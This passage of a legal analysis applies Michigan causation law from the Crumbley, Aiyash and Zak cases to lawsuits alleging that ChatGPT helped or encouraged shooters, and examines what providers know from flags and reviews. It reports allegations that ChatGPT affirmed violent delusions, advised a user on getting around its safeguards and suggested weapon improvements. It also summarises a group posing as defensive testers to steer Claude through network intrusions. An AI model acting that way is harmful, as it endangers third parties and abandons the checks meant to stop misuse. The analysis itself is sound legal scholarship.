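The parents objected that no parent could foresee their child committing a mass shooting. Murray answered that the number of victims was less relevant than whether the parents could foresee that their son "would shoot someone that day". This helps prosecutors a good deal, because the more generally a court describes the harm, the easier it is to say that a defendant should have expected it.

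Murray also questioned whether the son's crime was an intervening cause at all. In the earlier Michigan cases, the other cause had nothing to do with the defendant: a horse's kick, a badly designed highway ramp, a cyclist who rode in front of a car, or a pedestrian's drunkenness. But the Crumbleys' conduct was "inexorably intertwined" with their son's. Murray relied on more than the family relationship, pointing out that the parents had helped leave the boy's condition untreated, given him the weapon and refused to remove him from the school.

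This part of the opinion is tentative, since Murray wrote only that the panel "question[ed]" the usual label. It draws on a distinction in criminal law between a responsive cause, which is a reaction to what the defendant did, and a coincidental one, which merely happens afterwards. A doctor's treatment of a stab wound is responsive, and the horse's kick was coincidental. A school shooting fits neither description neatly. The boy wrote in his journal that having no help for his mental problems was causing him to attack the school, but he also planned the attack himself. The panel's decision depends on foreseeability and would stand without the remarks about intertwining.

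### Limits on the ruling

The judges shared the parents' worry that prosecutors might use the decision against families with weaker links to a child's crime, and Murray set three limits on it. One was that the general rule about deliberate crimes stays in place. He presented the case as a familiar kind of exception and compared it to *Rideout*, in which the victim of a car crash reached safety, left it and died in a second collision. Leaving a safe place generally breaks the chain of causation, but the Michigan Supreme Court (2007) said that a reasonable jury could find that victim's decision to leave foreseeable.

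The decision was also limited to these parents' acts and omissions in the face of facts "of which they were fully aware". Every precedent depends on its facts to some degree, but Murray cited a line of Michigan cases to show that this is especially true when the court expressly says so. A later judge would therefore find it hard to treat the opinion as a general rule about negligent suppliers.

The remaining limit concerned the standard of proof. A Michigan judge can send a felony charge to trial on probable cause, which means enough evidence for a cautious person to reasonably believe the defendant is guilty. Fortune (2023) described this as a low threshold. Murray's panel asked only whether the district judge's conclusion that prosecutors had met it was outside the range of reasonable outcomes, rather than deciding the question itself. The panel therefore held only that a judge could reasonably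 think that a juror could reasonably find the shooting foreseeable, based on evidence from a two-day hearing, before the defence had made its case. The Michigan Supreme Court left the decision standing in October 2023 with a one-sentence order, saying only that it was not persuaded to review the question.

The Court of Appeals has not yet ruled on whether the much fuller evidence at the two trials was sufficient to convict, so for now the Crumbley case is weaker legal authority than the convictions suggest.

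### The drawing and the gun

Judge Michael Riordan agreed with everything Murray wrote but added his own opinion, which is more useful for other cases because he tried to say which facts mattered. He began by saying that the law does not punish "subpar, odd, or eccentric parenting" or insensitivity to a child's depression. Nor does it make parents criminals merely because a troubled child had access to something dangerous. Riordan saw no principled reason why parents should automatically be guilty of a crime if they let a troubled teenager drive and he uses the car to hurt someone, and he thought the same about a knife or a gun.

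Riordan thought the drawing separated the Crumbleys from those parents. The bleeding figure in it could not have shot itself that way, so the natural inference was that someone else had shot it. Hopkins, the school counsellor, had worried about suicide, but Riordan thought the drawing was also evidence that the boy was thinking about shooting another person. He wrote that without it the appeal might easily have gone the other way.

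But Hopkins had seen the drawing too, and prosecutors did not charge him. Riordan's explanation was that Hopkins did not know about the new gun. Hopkins knew that the boy went shooting as a hobby, but he could reasonably have assumed that only the parents had access to the weapon. He might have inferred that the boy was thinking of hurting people, but nothing suggested he knew the boy had the means. A shooting that day was therefore much less foreseeable to him than to the parents.

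Together, these two comparisons give a test for whether a defendant could foresee a deliberate crime. The defendant must have known of evidence that a particular person was contemplating violence against others, and known that this person had the means to carry it out. Parents who leave a car or a gun within reach of an unhappy child know only about the means. Hopkins had evidence of the intent but did not know about the means, while the Crumbleys knew about both.

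Riordan did not state the test in those words, and neither of the other judges joined his opinion, so the test is not binding even in Michigan. It is a fairly safe inference from his reasoning, though, because his explanation of why prosecutors could charge the parents without charging Hopkins depends on both parts of the test.

Riordan's treatment of Hopkins also settles, at least for him, an ambiguity in foreseeability. The standard is objective, so it concerns what a reasonable person would have expected, not what the defendant expected. Yet Riordan applied it only to the facts that Hopkins had. He did not consider what Hopkins would have learned by asking the parents whether there was a gun at home, an obvious question given the trip to the shooting range and the drawing. On this approach, a defendant must draw reasonable conclusions from what he knows, but causation does not depend on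 what he could have found out.

However, knowing about the intent and the means cannot be enough for guilt. Kira Pennock, the barn owner, knew about the drawing and the family's guns. She was alarmed and recommended that the boy spend time with horses as therapy. Nobody has suggested that she committed manslaughter, because she had not given him the gun and had no authority to take him out of school. The test covers only whether a crime was foreseeable, and a prosecutor must still prove that the defendant contributed to the crime or failed in a duty to prevent it.

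### The clerk who locked the door

*People v Aiyash*, the gas-station case, was the first serious test of these ideas. At about three in the morning on May 6, 2023, Samuel McCray tried to buy snacks and drinks in Detroit, worth $3.80 according to The Independent, but his card failed. He threatened to kill the clerk, Al-Hassan Aiyash, saying more than once that he would put his "brains on the floor", and headed for the exit with the goods. Aiyash, who was behind bulletproof glass, locked the only door by remote control and mocked him. Three other customers, trapped inside, begged Aiyash to open it. He unlocked it after several minutes, but apparently nobody noticed. About four minutes after the door locked, McCray shot all three, killing Gregory Kelly.

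In some respects the case against Aiyash looks stronger than the one against the Crumbleys. McCray had threatened murder aloud, whereas the Oxford gunman had only drawn a picture and then scribbled over it. Aiyash had also put the victims in danger by his own deliberate act, and he could have ended the danger at any moment by pressing a button. Two lower courts thought the evidence justified a trial, although one called it a close case. O'Brien and her colleagues applied the same deferential standard that had helped the prosecution in Crumbley, but they still threw out the charge.

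Their reasons fit the intent-and-means test closely. On means, one of the customers, David Langston, had seen a gun under McCray's shirt, but nothing suggested that Aiyash knew McCray was armed. On intent, O'Brien discounted the threats because McCray was angry about four dollars' worth of goods and the people he threatened did not seem to believe him. Even Langston, who knew about the gun, walked up to McCray and tried to calm him down. Aiyash had never dealt with McCray before and did not know of any mental illness or of any quarrel between him and the other customers. He could foresee that locking the door would make McCray angry, but not that McCray would turn on bystanders.

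The panel's view of the threats is debatable. A threat to put someone's brains on the floor at least hints at a gun, and people trapped in a room with an angry man may stand near him because they have nowhere else to go. The bulletproof glass also weakens the defence, since shops install it because some customers carry guns. O'Brien mentioned the glass but drew no conclusion from it. If she was right not to, then knowing that some customers are armed and violent does not amount to knowing that this one is. The same distinction is central to any case against an AI provider.

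O'Brien also relied on *People v Marshall*, a 1961 decision about a man who gave his car keys to a drunken friend. The friend drove the wrong way down a highway and killed another motorist. The man had broken a section of the vehicle code that forbade such lending, but he was not guilty of involuntary manslaughter. Foreseeability alone can't easily explain this result, because a fatal crash is a fairly obvious consequence of giving a drunk person a car. The decision suggests that Michigan courts have been reluctant to convict suppliers of homicide even when the danger was plain, and more willing to convict them under a narrower statute that punishes the act of supplying.

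### The man who sold the gun

An older case is closer to the Crumbleys' in that the defendant had supplied the murder weapon. Michigan lawyers usually call it *People v Zak*, but the opinion also appears as *People v. Anderson* (Sawyer, 1990), after the other defendant. Zak had bought a gun from a dealer, Richard Solo, and sold it to Anderson, a collector. Solo demanded that Zak register the gun, which was still in Solo's name. Anderson refused, apparently because he had fitted it with an illegal silencer. In July 1985 Zak and Anderson went to Solo's flat in Detroit, and Anderson shot him dead. A witness who had come with them testified that they had planned the killing, which Zak denied.

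The jury convicted Zak of second-degree murder. On appeal, Zak himself argued that selling a gun to an unstable man was grossly negligent, and that the jury should therefore have had the option of convicting him of involuntary manslaughter, a lesser crime. Sawyer rejected this argument and upheld the murder conviction, reasoning that nobody could negligently assist a murder. In his view, Zak was guilty of murder as an accomplice if he knew about the plan and helped, and was not criminally responsible for the death at all if he did not know.

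Several of Sawyer's reasons fit the intent-and-means test. Even if Anderson was unstable, there was no evidence that he was likely to shoot anyone with the gun or that Zak knew he was. Zak supplied the means, but when he sold the gun he had no sign that Anderson intended to shoot anyone. Sawyer added that Anderson already owned other guns, so it was "merely fortuitous" that he used this one. OpenAI's point about web searches similarly implies that the killer could have got what he needed elsewhere.

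Sawyer's other reasons are harder to reconcile with Crumbley. He classed the sale as a condition of the killing, like the victim's birth, rather than a cause. He also adopted the principle that a person who makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to exploit a situation becomes the proximate cause of what follows. The Oxford gunman, who pleaded guilty to premeditated murder, acted as deliberately as Anderson did.

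In a footnote, Murray distinguished *Zak* on its facts, because the Crumbleys had given their son the gun as a gift, had let him stay at school and had significant evidence that he meant to use it on someone. Those differences answer the point about what Zak knew, but not the principle about free choices, which, if sound, would have protected the Crumbleys however many warnings they had received. Murray's panel was free to depart from that principle, because Michigan's court rules require panels to follow only published decisions issued since November 1, 1990, and Sawyer's came out in June 1990. But the panel did so without explaining what was wrong with the principle.

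In practice, Crumbley created a category between Sawyer's two alternatives. A defendant who does not share the killer's purpose, and so is not an accomplice, may still be guilty of manslaughter if he had strong evidence of that purpose and had supplied the weapon. An AI provider would fall into this middle category, if any.

### Why a civil claim is easier

O'Brien explained the lighter civil standard by saying that criminal law requires a more direct causal connection between conduct and harm than civil law does. This claim has limited legal support. She took it from a judge's partial dissent in a 1993 case, and the Michigan Supreme Court expressly denied in a footnote in *Schaefer* that it was adopting a stricter form of proximate cause for criminal cases. A future court might well decide that the causal test is the same in civil and criminal cases.

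Civil claims would still be easier to win, because the burden of proof is lighter and ordinary negligence is usually enough. Courts may also be less strict about what exactly the defendant should have foreseen. O'Brien required that both the harm and the way it came about be reasonably foreseeable. In *Ross v Glaser*, a civil case about a father and his grown son, Kelly (1997) wrote that a defendant need not have anticipated the manner of injury in specific detail.

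That son, Anthony Glaser, had paranoid schizophrenia and was in a violent feud with a neighbouring family. In September 1991, after some youths taunted him outside the house, he ran in and shouted for his father to hand him one of his guns. His father handed one over, then tried to restrain him and called for neighbours to fetch the police. Anthony drove off and within minutes shot someone from the other side of the feud. Anthony had not said he would kill anyone, and the evidence of intent was his illness, his rages and the ongoing confrontation. Kelly held that this evidence was enough for a jury to consider the father's liability.

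The father argued that he had no duty to control an adult. Kelly replied that the father had put a loaded gun in his son's hands, so he was accused of more than failing to stop him. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from a third person unless a special relationship creates one, but they have a duty not to create an unreasonable risk by their own acts. This reasoning makes the family relationship much less important than it was in the Crumbley prosecution. The opinion has limited weight, though, because one of the three judges dissented and another agreed only with the result.

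Kelly also contrasted the father with the retailer in *Buczkowski v McKay*, an earlier case in which Michigan's Supreme Court refused to hold it responsible for selling ammunition to a customer who later injured someone with it. The customer had not acted threateningly, and a duty to question every buyer would have made lawful products more expensive or harder to get. The father, by contrast, knew his son's history, and a duty not to hand him a loaded gun placed no burden on the public. An AI company with millions of customers will want to be treated like the retailer.

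Civil claims are not always easier to win than criminal cases. Michigan Public reported in September 2024 that the Oxford families' claims over the school's conduct had failed because of governmental immunity, which plaintiffs can typically overcome only by showing gross negligence. Private companies do not have this immunity.

### What a court outside Michigan could borrow

The idea in *Crumbley* that applies most easily to other cases is that a deliberate crime does not automatically relieve everyone else of responsibility. Murray was quoting an Arizona appeals court, which had accepted in 2014 that a defendant can cause harm by increasing the foreseeable risk that a second person will inflict it. A judge in Florida or California could adopt that principle and use Riordan's comparison of the parents and the counsellor to decide what a defendant must have known. If she takes guidance from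 *Crumbley*, she would have good reason to consult *Aiyash* too, because it shows how Michigan's own judges have read *Crumbley*.

Courts in other states may reason differently. In *State v Ayers*, Justice Harris of the Iowa Supreme Court reversed the involuntary manslaughter conviction of a man who had supplied a handgun to a minor. Harris called the man's conduct "plainly outrageous and clearly criminal" but agreed with him that it was not manslaughter. Joshua Dressler also warns against relying too heavily on foreseeability in his criminal-law treatise, on which both Murray and Sawyer drew. In *§ 14.03 Proximate Cause (or "Legal Cause")*, he describes the "linchpin" formula as "a bit of an overstatement", because criminal law also tends to separate responsive causes from coincidental ones. A court could even prefer Sawyer's principle that a free and deliberate killing has only one proximate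 cause, the killer's choice. Under that principle, a supplier who did not share the killer's purpose would escape a homicide conviction however obvious the danger was.

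## What chatbots contributed to recent shootings

The defendants in the Michigan cases had done something physical, such as buying a pistol, lending car keys or locking a door. A chatbot supplies only text, but that text might inform a would-be killer, help him plan or encourage him. People suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT did all three. No court has tried their claims. Accounts of the conversations come mostly from plaintiffs and journalists' unnamed sources, apart from what OpenAI has admitted and the chat logs that police have released.

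### Florida State University, April 2025

Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, of opening fire near the student union just before noon on April 17, 2025. Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba died. The attack lasted about three minutes, until a campus police officer shot the gunman, according to FOX 35's *FSU shooting report reveals timeline, gunman's actions, his weapons*. A grand jury indicted Ikner on two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder. His trial was due to begin in October 2026, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*.

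The grand jury also found that the gunman had "acted alone" and found no evidence that anyone had helped him. This has little bearing on the chatbot, because the grand jury was responding to rumours about human accomplices, almost a year before Florida opened its criminal investigation of OpenAI.

The best-documented exchanges are Ikner's questions about when the student union was busiest and how the country would react to a shooting. Chabba's family also alleges that he messaged ChatGPT thousands of times, that it helped him with the logistics of the attack, and that it "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). The complete logs would show how many messages he sent, but he was a student, and many of them could have been about homework. Whether the replies encouraged him is a matter of interpretation.

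The family sued in federal court in Tallahassee on May 10, 2026. The suit named both OpenAI and Ikner as defendants (Zaru, *Family of FSU shooting victim files lawsuit*, 2026), so the family can blame the company without denying that the gunman was also responsible. It mainly alleges that ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards when Ikner asked his questions (Central Florida Public Media, *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role*, 2026). Lawyers for Morales's wife had said in April that they were preparing a separate suit. In August, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, 2026).

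OpenAI says that after the shooting it found an account it believed was the suspect's and volunteered it to the police (Claims Journal, 2026). It has also asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

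A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim. That makes OpenAI's argument about knowledge harder to win at this stage, because the company has to show that even the conversations the plaintiff describes would not have revealed the plan. Its argument about warning partly concerns time. The questions about the union came only hours before the attack. If a warning had been based on them alone, the police would have had to receive it, identify the student and find him before noon. If earlier messages contained clear signs of violence, there was more time.

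The parties also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI's conduct. One victim's widow has told the court that it does not, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on dismissal yet.

### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She went on to kill five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

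OpenAI does not dispute that it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, or that she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. In the spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Altman thereby conceded that OpenAI should have alerted them, but not that doing so would have saved anyone.

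The plaintiffs allege that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", that a safety team reviewed it and urged managers to notify the authorities, and that the company's leaders chose only to deactivate it. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's stated policy is to notify police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI may well argue that the risk was not imminent in June 2025, eight months before the shooting.

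Less is certain about what ChatGPT contributed to the attack itself. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September and November that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards, called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later suggested improvements to it. The November report relied on unnamed sources. If both reports are accurate, ChatGPT encouraged her and gave her technical help tailored to her project, which is more than the Florida questions about busy hours show. But advice about the device would be a cause of the deaths only if it affected the attack; otherwise it is evidence of poor safeguards.

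Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Their suits allege negligence and claim that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product that reinforced violent thoughts instead of challenging them. In September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed more suits. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported 30 new suits and the provincial premier's complaint that OpenAI had walked away from mediation.

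OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company said the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. That argument is about where to hold a trial, but it also suggests whom OpenAI might blame at one. Three days later, the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, which makes it harder for the company to present the California cases as an affront to the province.

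In the main ruling so far, on December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the shooter's chat logs released on December 8. OpenAI had wanted them sealed, citing the police investigation, the province's privacy law and a US statute on electronic communications. Corley found that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy and that OpenAI had not shown that the statute applied to ChatGPT. She withheld conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" about weapons, which the plaintiffs had asked her to redact. Her description suggests that the logs contain more than vague talk of violence, but she did not rule on negligence or causation.

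### Other violence, and suicides

The best-known earlier suit over a killing concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg's paranoid beliefs, including that his mother was spying on him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and then gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him.

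In lawsuits over users who killed only themselves, the plaintiffs say that the product harmed the person using it. They do not have to show that the company owed a duty to a stranger, or that it should answer for a crime against one. The parents' convictions are therefore a poor guide to suicide cases, and a family's win in such a case would not show that a provider is liable for murders. The Adams suit also involves a suicide, but her estate is suing over what a user did to her.

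### Whether the killings would have happened anyway

The plaintiffs in the shooting cases complain about what ChatGPT wrote and, in the Canadian case, also about what OpenAI failed to do. The but-for test works differently for each kind of complaint.

OpenAI's defence that the facts were available elsewhere is strongest for plain information. For example, a student at Florida State could have found out when the student union was busy by going there.

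However, this defence works only if the gunman would have attacked at the same hour anyway. In the Crumbley opinion, Murray asked only about killings "that day". Under that approach, Chabba's family would not need to show that ChatGPT turned a harmless student into a killer. Chabba worked for a catering company and was on campus around lunchtime. If the chatbot's answer led the gunman to choose noon over mid-afternoon, it may have been a but-for cause of Chabba's death, even if other people would have died later.

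The gunman parked near the union at 11:07, got in and out of his vehicle several times, and began shooting fifty minutes later, according to Caputo (2025), in *Hero Cop, Jammed Gun Saved Lives During FSU Shooting, Indictment Reveals*. He may have been waiting for the crowd that ChatGPT had led him to expect, or he may have been losing his nerve. Even if ChatGPT's answer determined when he began shooting, a jury might think it too ordinary to be a proximate cause, since thousands of people ask when places are busy.

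Jay Edelson, who represents the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, rejects the comparison with a search engine. "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" he said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). A search engine returns pages that other people wrote for general readers, while a chatbot can combine their contents, fit them to the user's circumstances and answer follow-up questions. Someone who would have given up after an hour of searching might carry on with that help.

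Experiments can partly show how much difference such help makes, for example by comparing people who have a chatbot and a search engine with people who have only the search engine. OpenAI ran a test like this on biological threats and published it in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The 100 participants, half of them experts with doctorates and half students, worked on planning tasks. Those with access to GPT-4, then the company's best model, scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten among the experts and 0.25 among the students. The differences were too small to rule out chance.

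That result gives OpenAI only modest support. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, and a study of volunteers cannot measure how much a chatbot would help someone who wants to kill. But making a biological weapon is far harder than shooting people in a school, so a chatbot can add less to the planning of a shooting. The Oxford gunman planned his attack a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the main thing he needed was a gun.

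The availability of facts elsewhere is almost no answer to the Adams suit, which concerns encouragement, because a search engine does not give a man replies that affirm his suspicions about his mother. OpenAI could still argue that people can find encouragement elsewhere too. For example, according to Colin Gray's lawyer, Gray's son was deeply involved in an online community devoted to mass shooters.

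The larger difficulty with encouragement is proving that it changed anyone's mind. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who is sceptical of the suits, told NPR that what causes someone to commit an atrocity "is often not clear". Chat logs give plaintiffs better evidence than they would have about a friend's bad influence, because the logs preserve both sides of the conversation in order. A jury could see whether the user arrived with a plan or developed one over weeks of agreeable replies. But the logs would not show what the user would have done without those replies, and a person who asks for approval of violence may already have decided on it.

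In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a man who had bought the book murdered three people. The case shows that a publisher of instructions can face a civil claim for a deliberate killing. It does not help much with the but-for test, because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it had assisted the killer. It had also conceded that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI makes no such concessions, though ChatGPT can tailor its replies to one reader's situation, which a printed manual cannot do.

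The other complaint in the Tumbler Ridge suits is that OpenAI failed to call the police. The comparison with search engines doesn't apply to this complaint, which depends on what the police would have done if called. British Columbia's government says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (the RCMP is Canada's federal police force, which also polices much of the province). But plaintiffs in a civil case ordinarily have to show that the call would probably have prevented it, not just that it could have.

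A report in June 2025 could have prevented the shooting only if officers had taken it seriously, found grounds to act, and done something whose effects lasted until the following February, such as removing guns or getting her into treatment. That is plausible but far from certain. A later report might have been more effective if messages on the second account showed that the attack was getting closer. The Crumbleys' failure to take their son home was much easier to connect to the deaths, because his shooting followed within two hours.

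California's courts phrase the test a little differently. Under their standard civil instruction, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so OpenAI could raise the same objections there, and the plaintiffs would still have to answer them.

### The pistol in the Florida case

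The Florida shooting also involved a family gun, so the two kinds of supplier can be compared in one event. The pistol belonged to the accused student's stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. Local 10's *FSU shooting suspect’s stepmother is veteran deputy* (2025) reports that it was her former service weapon, which she bought when her department replaced it. The grand jury said that the student stole it from his father's bedside and also took a shotgun from the house. The shotgun malfunctioned when he first tried to fire it, so he left it in the vehicle and used the pistol.

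The pistol passes the but-for test much more easily than the chatbot does. If the pistol had been in a safe the shooter could not open, he would have arrived on campus with only a shotgun that did not work. He could not easily have replaced the pistol, since Florida law at the time barred people under 21 from buying guns. Without ChatGPT, however, he would have needed only minutes to find out almost anything he is known to have asked it about the campus.

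But the stepmother does not appear to have faced charges, although prosecutors do not seem to have announced clearing her. NewsNation's *FSU shooting* reported that Elizabeth Scherer, the former judge who presided over the Parkland school shooter's case, said at the time that a charge would depend on what the stepmother knew, whether she knew he was dangerous and exactly where the gun was. The public evidence on whether she knew he was dangerous favours her. The grand jury found no warning signs, only reports of "rude or awkward" remarks. Court records from an old custody dispute contain an allegation that he had several health and mental problems by the age of 11, but that is a much weaker warning than a drawing of a bleeding body on the morning of an attack.

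His age also helps her, because Florida's safe-storage law concerns guns within reach of children under 16, and he was 20. The sheriff said his access to weapons was no surprise, since he had taken part in several of the department's training programmes. A prosecutor could use that remark to show that the family knew he could get a gun, but it also suggests that experienced police officers saw no reason to keep guns away from him.

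Judge Riordan's reasoning in the Crumbley case depended on the parents knowing both that their son was thinking about violence and that he had a gun. In Florida, the household knew about the guns but apparently had no sign of a plan. ChatGPT received questions that look, at least in hindsight, like signs of a plan, but OpenAI had no control over the guns. The Crumbleys are easier to blame than the Florida household or OpenAI because they had both the warning and access to the gun.

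### When the system carries out the act

A person pulled the trigger in all of these shootings, but an AI agent, which can take actions such as running commands on a computer, can commit much more of a crime itself. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described how a group had directed its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations' networks and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

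The but-for test is easier to satisfy here because the logs record the system carrying out the intrusion, so nobody has to guess whether a reply influenced the user. The provider can still argue that the group would have used another company's model or done the work by hand. But a campaign run by hand might have been slower and reached fewer victims, so at least some of the harm would probably depend on the system the group used.

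Agents also change the order of events. When a gunman reads a chatbot's answer and then decides to shoot, his free choice comes between the provider's system and the deaths, and Sawyer thought that kind of choice should end a supplier's responsibility for a killing. When a user directs an agent to help with a crime, the user has already made the criminal choice before the system acts. If the provider runs the model on its own computers, its machines are working on the crime after that choice. A provider could reply that it made its own decision, to release the model, long before this user appeared, and that the crime is still entirely the user's idea. That reply is more persuasive for an open-weight model running on the user's machine.

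The group's deception further complicates the comparison with the Crumbleys. Anthropic said the group told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company, which is lawful work that involves many of the same steps. The Crumbleys' son hid his plan from his parents, but he did not persuade them that the drawing was part of a safety exercise. The parents' charge, manslaughter, would also fit few network intrusions because it requires a death. A prosecutor could consider it if a break-in killed someone, for example by shutting down a hospital's systems during an emergency.

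## What a provider knows about a dangerous user

Michigan's test of gross negligence first requires that the defendant knew of a danger to someone else. Every large AI provider knows of one in a loose sense. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people may talk to ChatGPT about violence in potentially dangerous ways. A prosecutor would have to show either that this kind of awareness is enough or that the provider knew something more about the user who went on to hurt someone.

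### General and specific knowledge

A provider has general knowledge when it knows that some users will misuse its system but not which ones. Its knowledge becomes specific when it learns facts that show a particular person is likely to cause harm. Every bar owner knows in general that some customers will drive home drunk, but an owner who watches a customer stagger towards his car has specific knowledge about that customer.

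The juries gave no reasons for convicting the parents, but prosecutors in Michigan and Georgia had relied on what the parents had seen and heard about their own sons, rather than on the common knowledge that teenagers sometimes misuse guns kept at home. The Crumbleys knew about the gun as well as the warnings. The day before the shooting, after the school complained that her son had been looking at ammunition, Jennifer Crumbley texted him to ask whether he had at least shown the staff "a pic of your new gun".

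The Crumbley opinion also shows that a court may give little weight to information a defendant could have read but apparently did not. The boy's phone was registered to his father, so the parents had access to the messages in which he joked about shooting up the school. But there was no evidence that they had seen those messages, and when Murray listed the facts that made a shooting foreseeable, he left out both the joke and the journal.

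A hosted provider's computers process every conversation, but its employees read almost none of them. Under Murray's approach, an unread conversation is more like the journal than the drawing, which both parents had seen. A program's processing of a message is not a person's awareness of it, so it would be a stretch for a prosecutor to tell jurors that a company "knew" whatever its model had received because its software processed each message to answer it.

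A provider with only general knowledge is therefore much like the shop that sold ammunition to an unthreatening customer. Michigan's Supreme Court refused to hold that shop responsible, even in a civil case.

### From no signal to a returning user

Riordan reasoned that the Crumbleys could foresee a shooting because they had evidence of what their son intended and knew he had the means. The point about intent applies easily to AI cases, but the point about means needs some adjustment. In a shooting, the means is a gun, and a provider knows only what a user chooses to type about any guns they have. If a user wants the system itself to do the damage, for example by breaking into a network, the provider always knows the user has the means because it is supplying the system.

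Most dangerous users probably give no warning. They ask ordinary questions or invent an innocent purpose, so the provider doesn't know about the intent or the gun. The Florida questions about the student union might be an example, unless earlier messages made the intent clearer. The provider of an open-weight model normally knows this little about every user, because it never receives their conversations.

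An automatic flag is harder to classify. OpenAI says it uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), blocklists and other tools to find conversations that may break its rules. A flag is some evidence of intent, but no one has that evidence until somebody opens the file. If the school had emailed the drawing to Jennifer Crumbley and she had not opened the message, she could easily be faulted for not looking, but it would be hard to say that she knew what her son had drawn.

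Once an employee has read the conversation, the provider's position is much closer to that of the parents. About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, and some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and wanted to tell the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The company's leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold". If this reporting is right, people at OpenAI knew the facts and disagreed about what they meant. (How the law combines the knowledge of different employees is a separate problem.) Under the third part of Michigan's test, the leaders could not rely on their own reading, because the standard is what a reasonable person would have seen.

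The Crumbleys knew about both the drawing and the pistol, but the reviewers may not have known whether the user had a gun. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, which does not establish that the user had a gun at the time. If nothing else in the conversations established it, OpenAI's position was arguably closer to that of the school counsellor, who saw the drawing but did not know about the pistol.

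The last situation is a suspended user who comes back. If the provider recognises the person and lets the new account continue, it has stronger knowledge than anyone discussed so far except the parents, because it has already judged this user's conduct serious enough for a ban and is choosing to supply the same person again. But a provider may not recognise the user. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had a system for catching banned users who open new accounts. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account only after her name became public. Because the company apparently had no idea that she had returned, it is difficult to prove that it "knew" of the danger from the new account, despite its specific knowledge of her. The facts better support a civil claim that OpenAI should have known, since it built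 the system because it expected banned users to return.

### How often a flag is right

Most flags are much weaker warnings than the drawing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a provider has 100 million users and a very good filter, and ten of the users reveal a real plan to attack someone. The filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Employees then read all the flagged conversations and keep eight of the real cases and 100 false ones.

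| Group | With a real plan | Without one | Share with a real plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 99,999,990 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the filter | 9 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Kept after human review | 8 | 100 | About 7% |

The false flags far outnumber the real ones because real plans are so rare. If 100 users had real plans and the same filter caught 90 of them, about one flag in 112 would be real.

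Before anyone reviews the flagged files, a provider cannot usefully foresee an attack by any particular user. A flagged user is about 9,000 times more likely than an average user to carry out an attack, but more than 99.9% of flagged users are still harmless. The provider can foresee that the roughly 10,000 files probably include a few dangerous people. That is a good reason to have someone read the files, but not to send all 10,000 names to the police.

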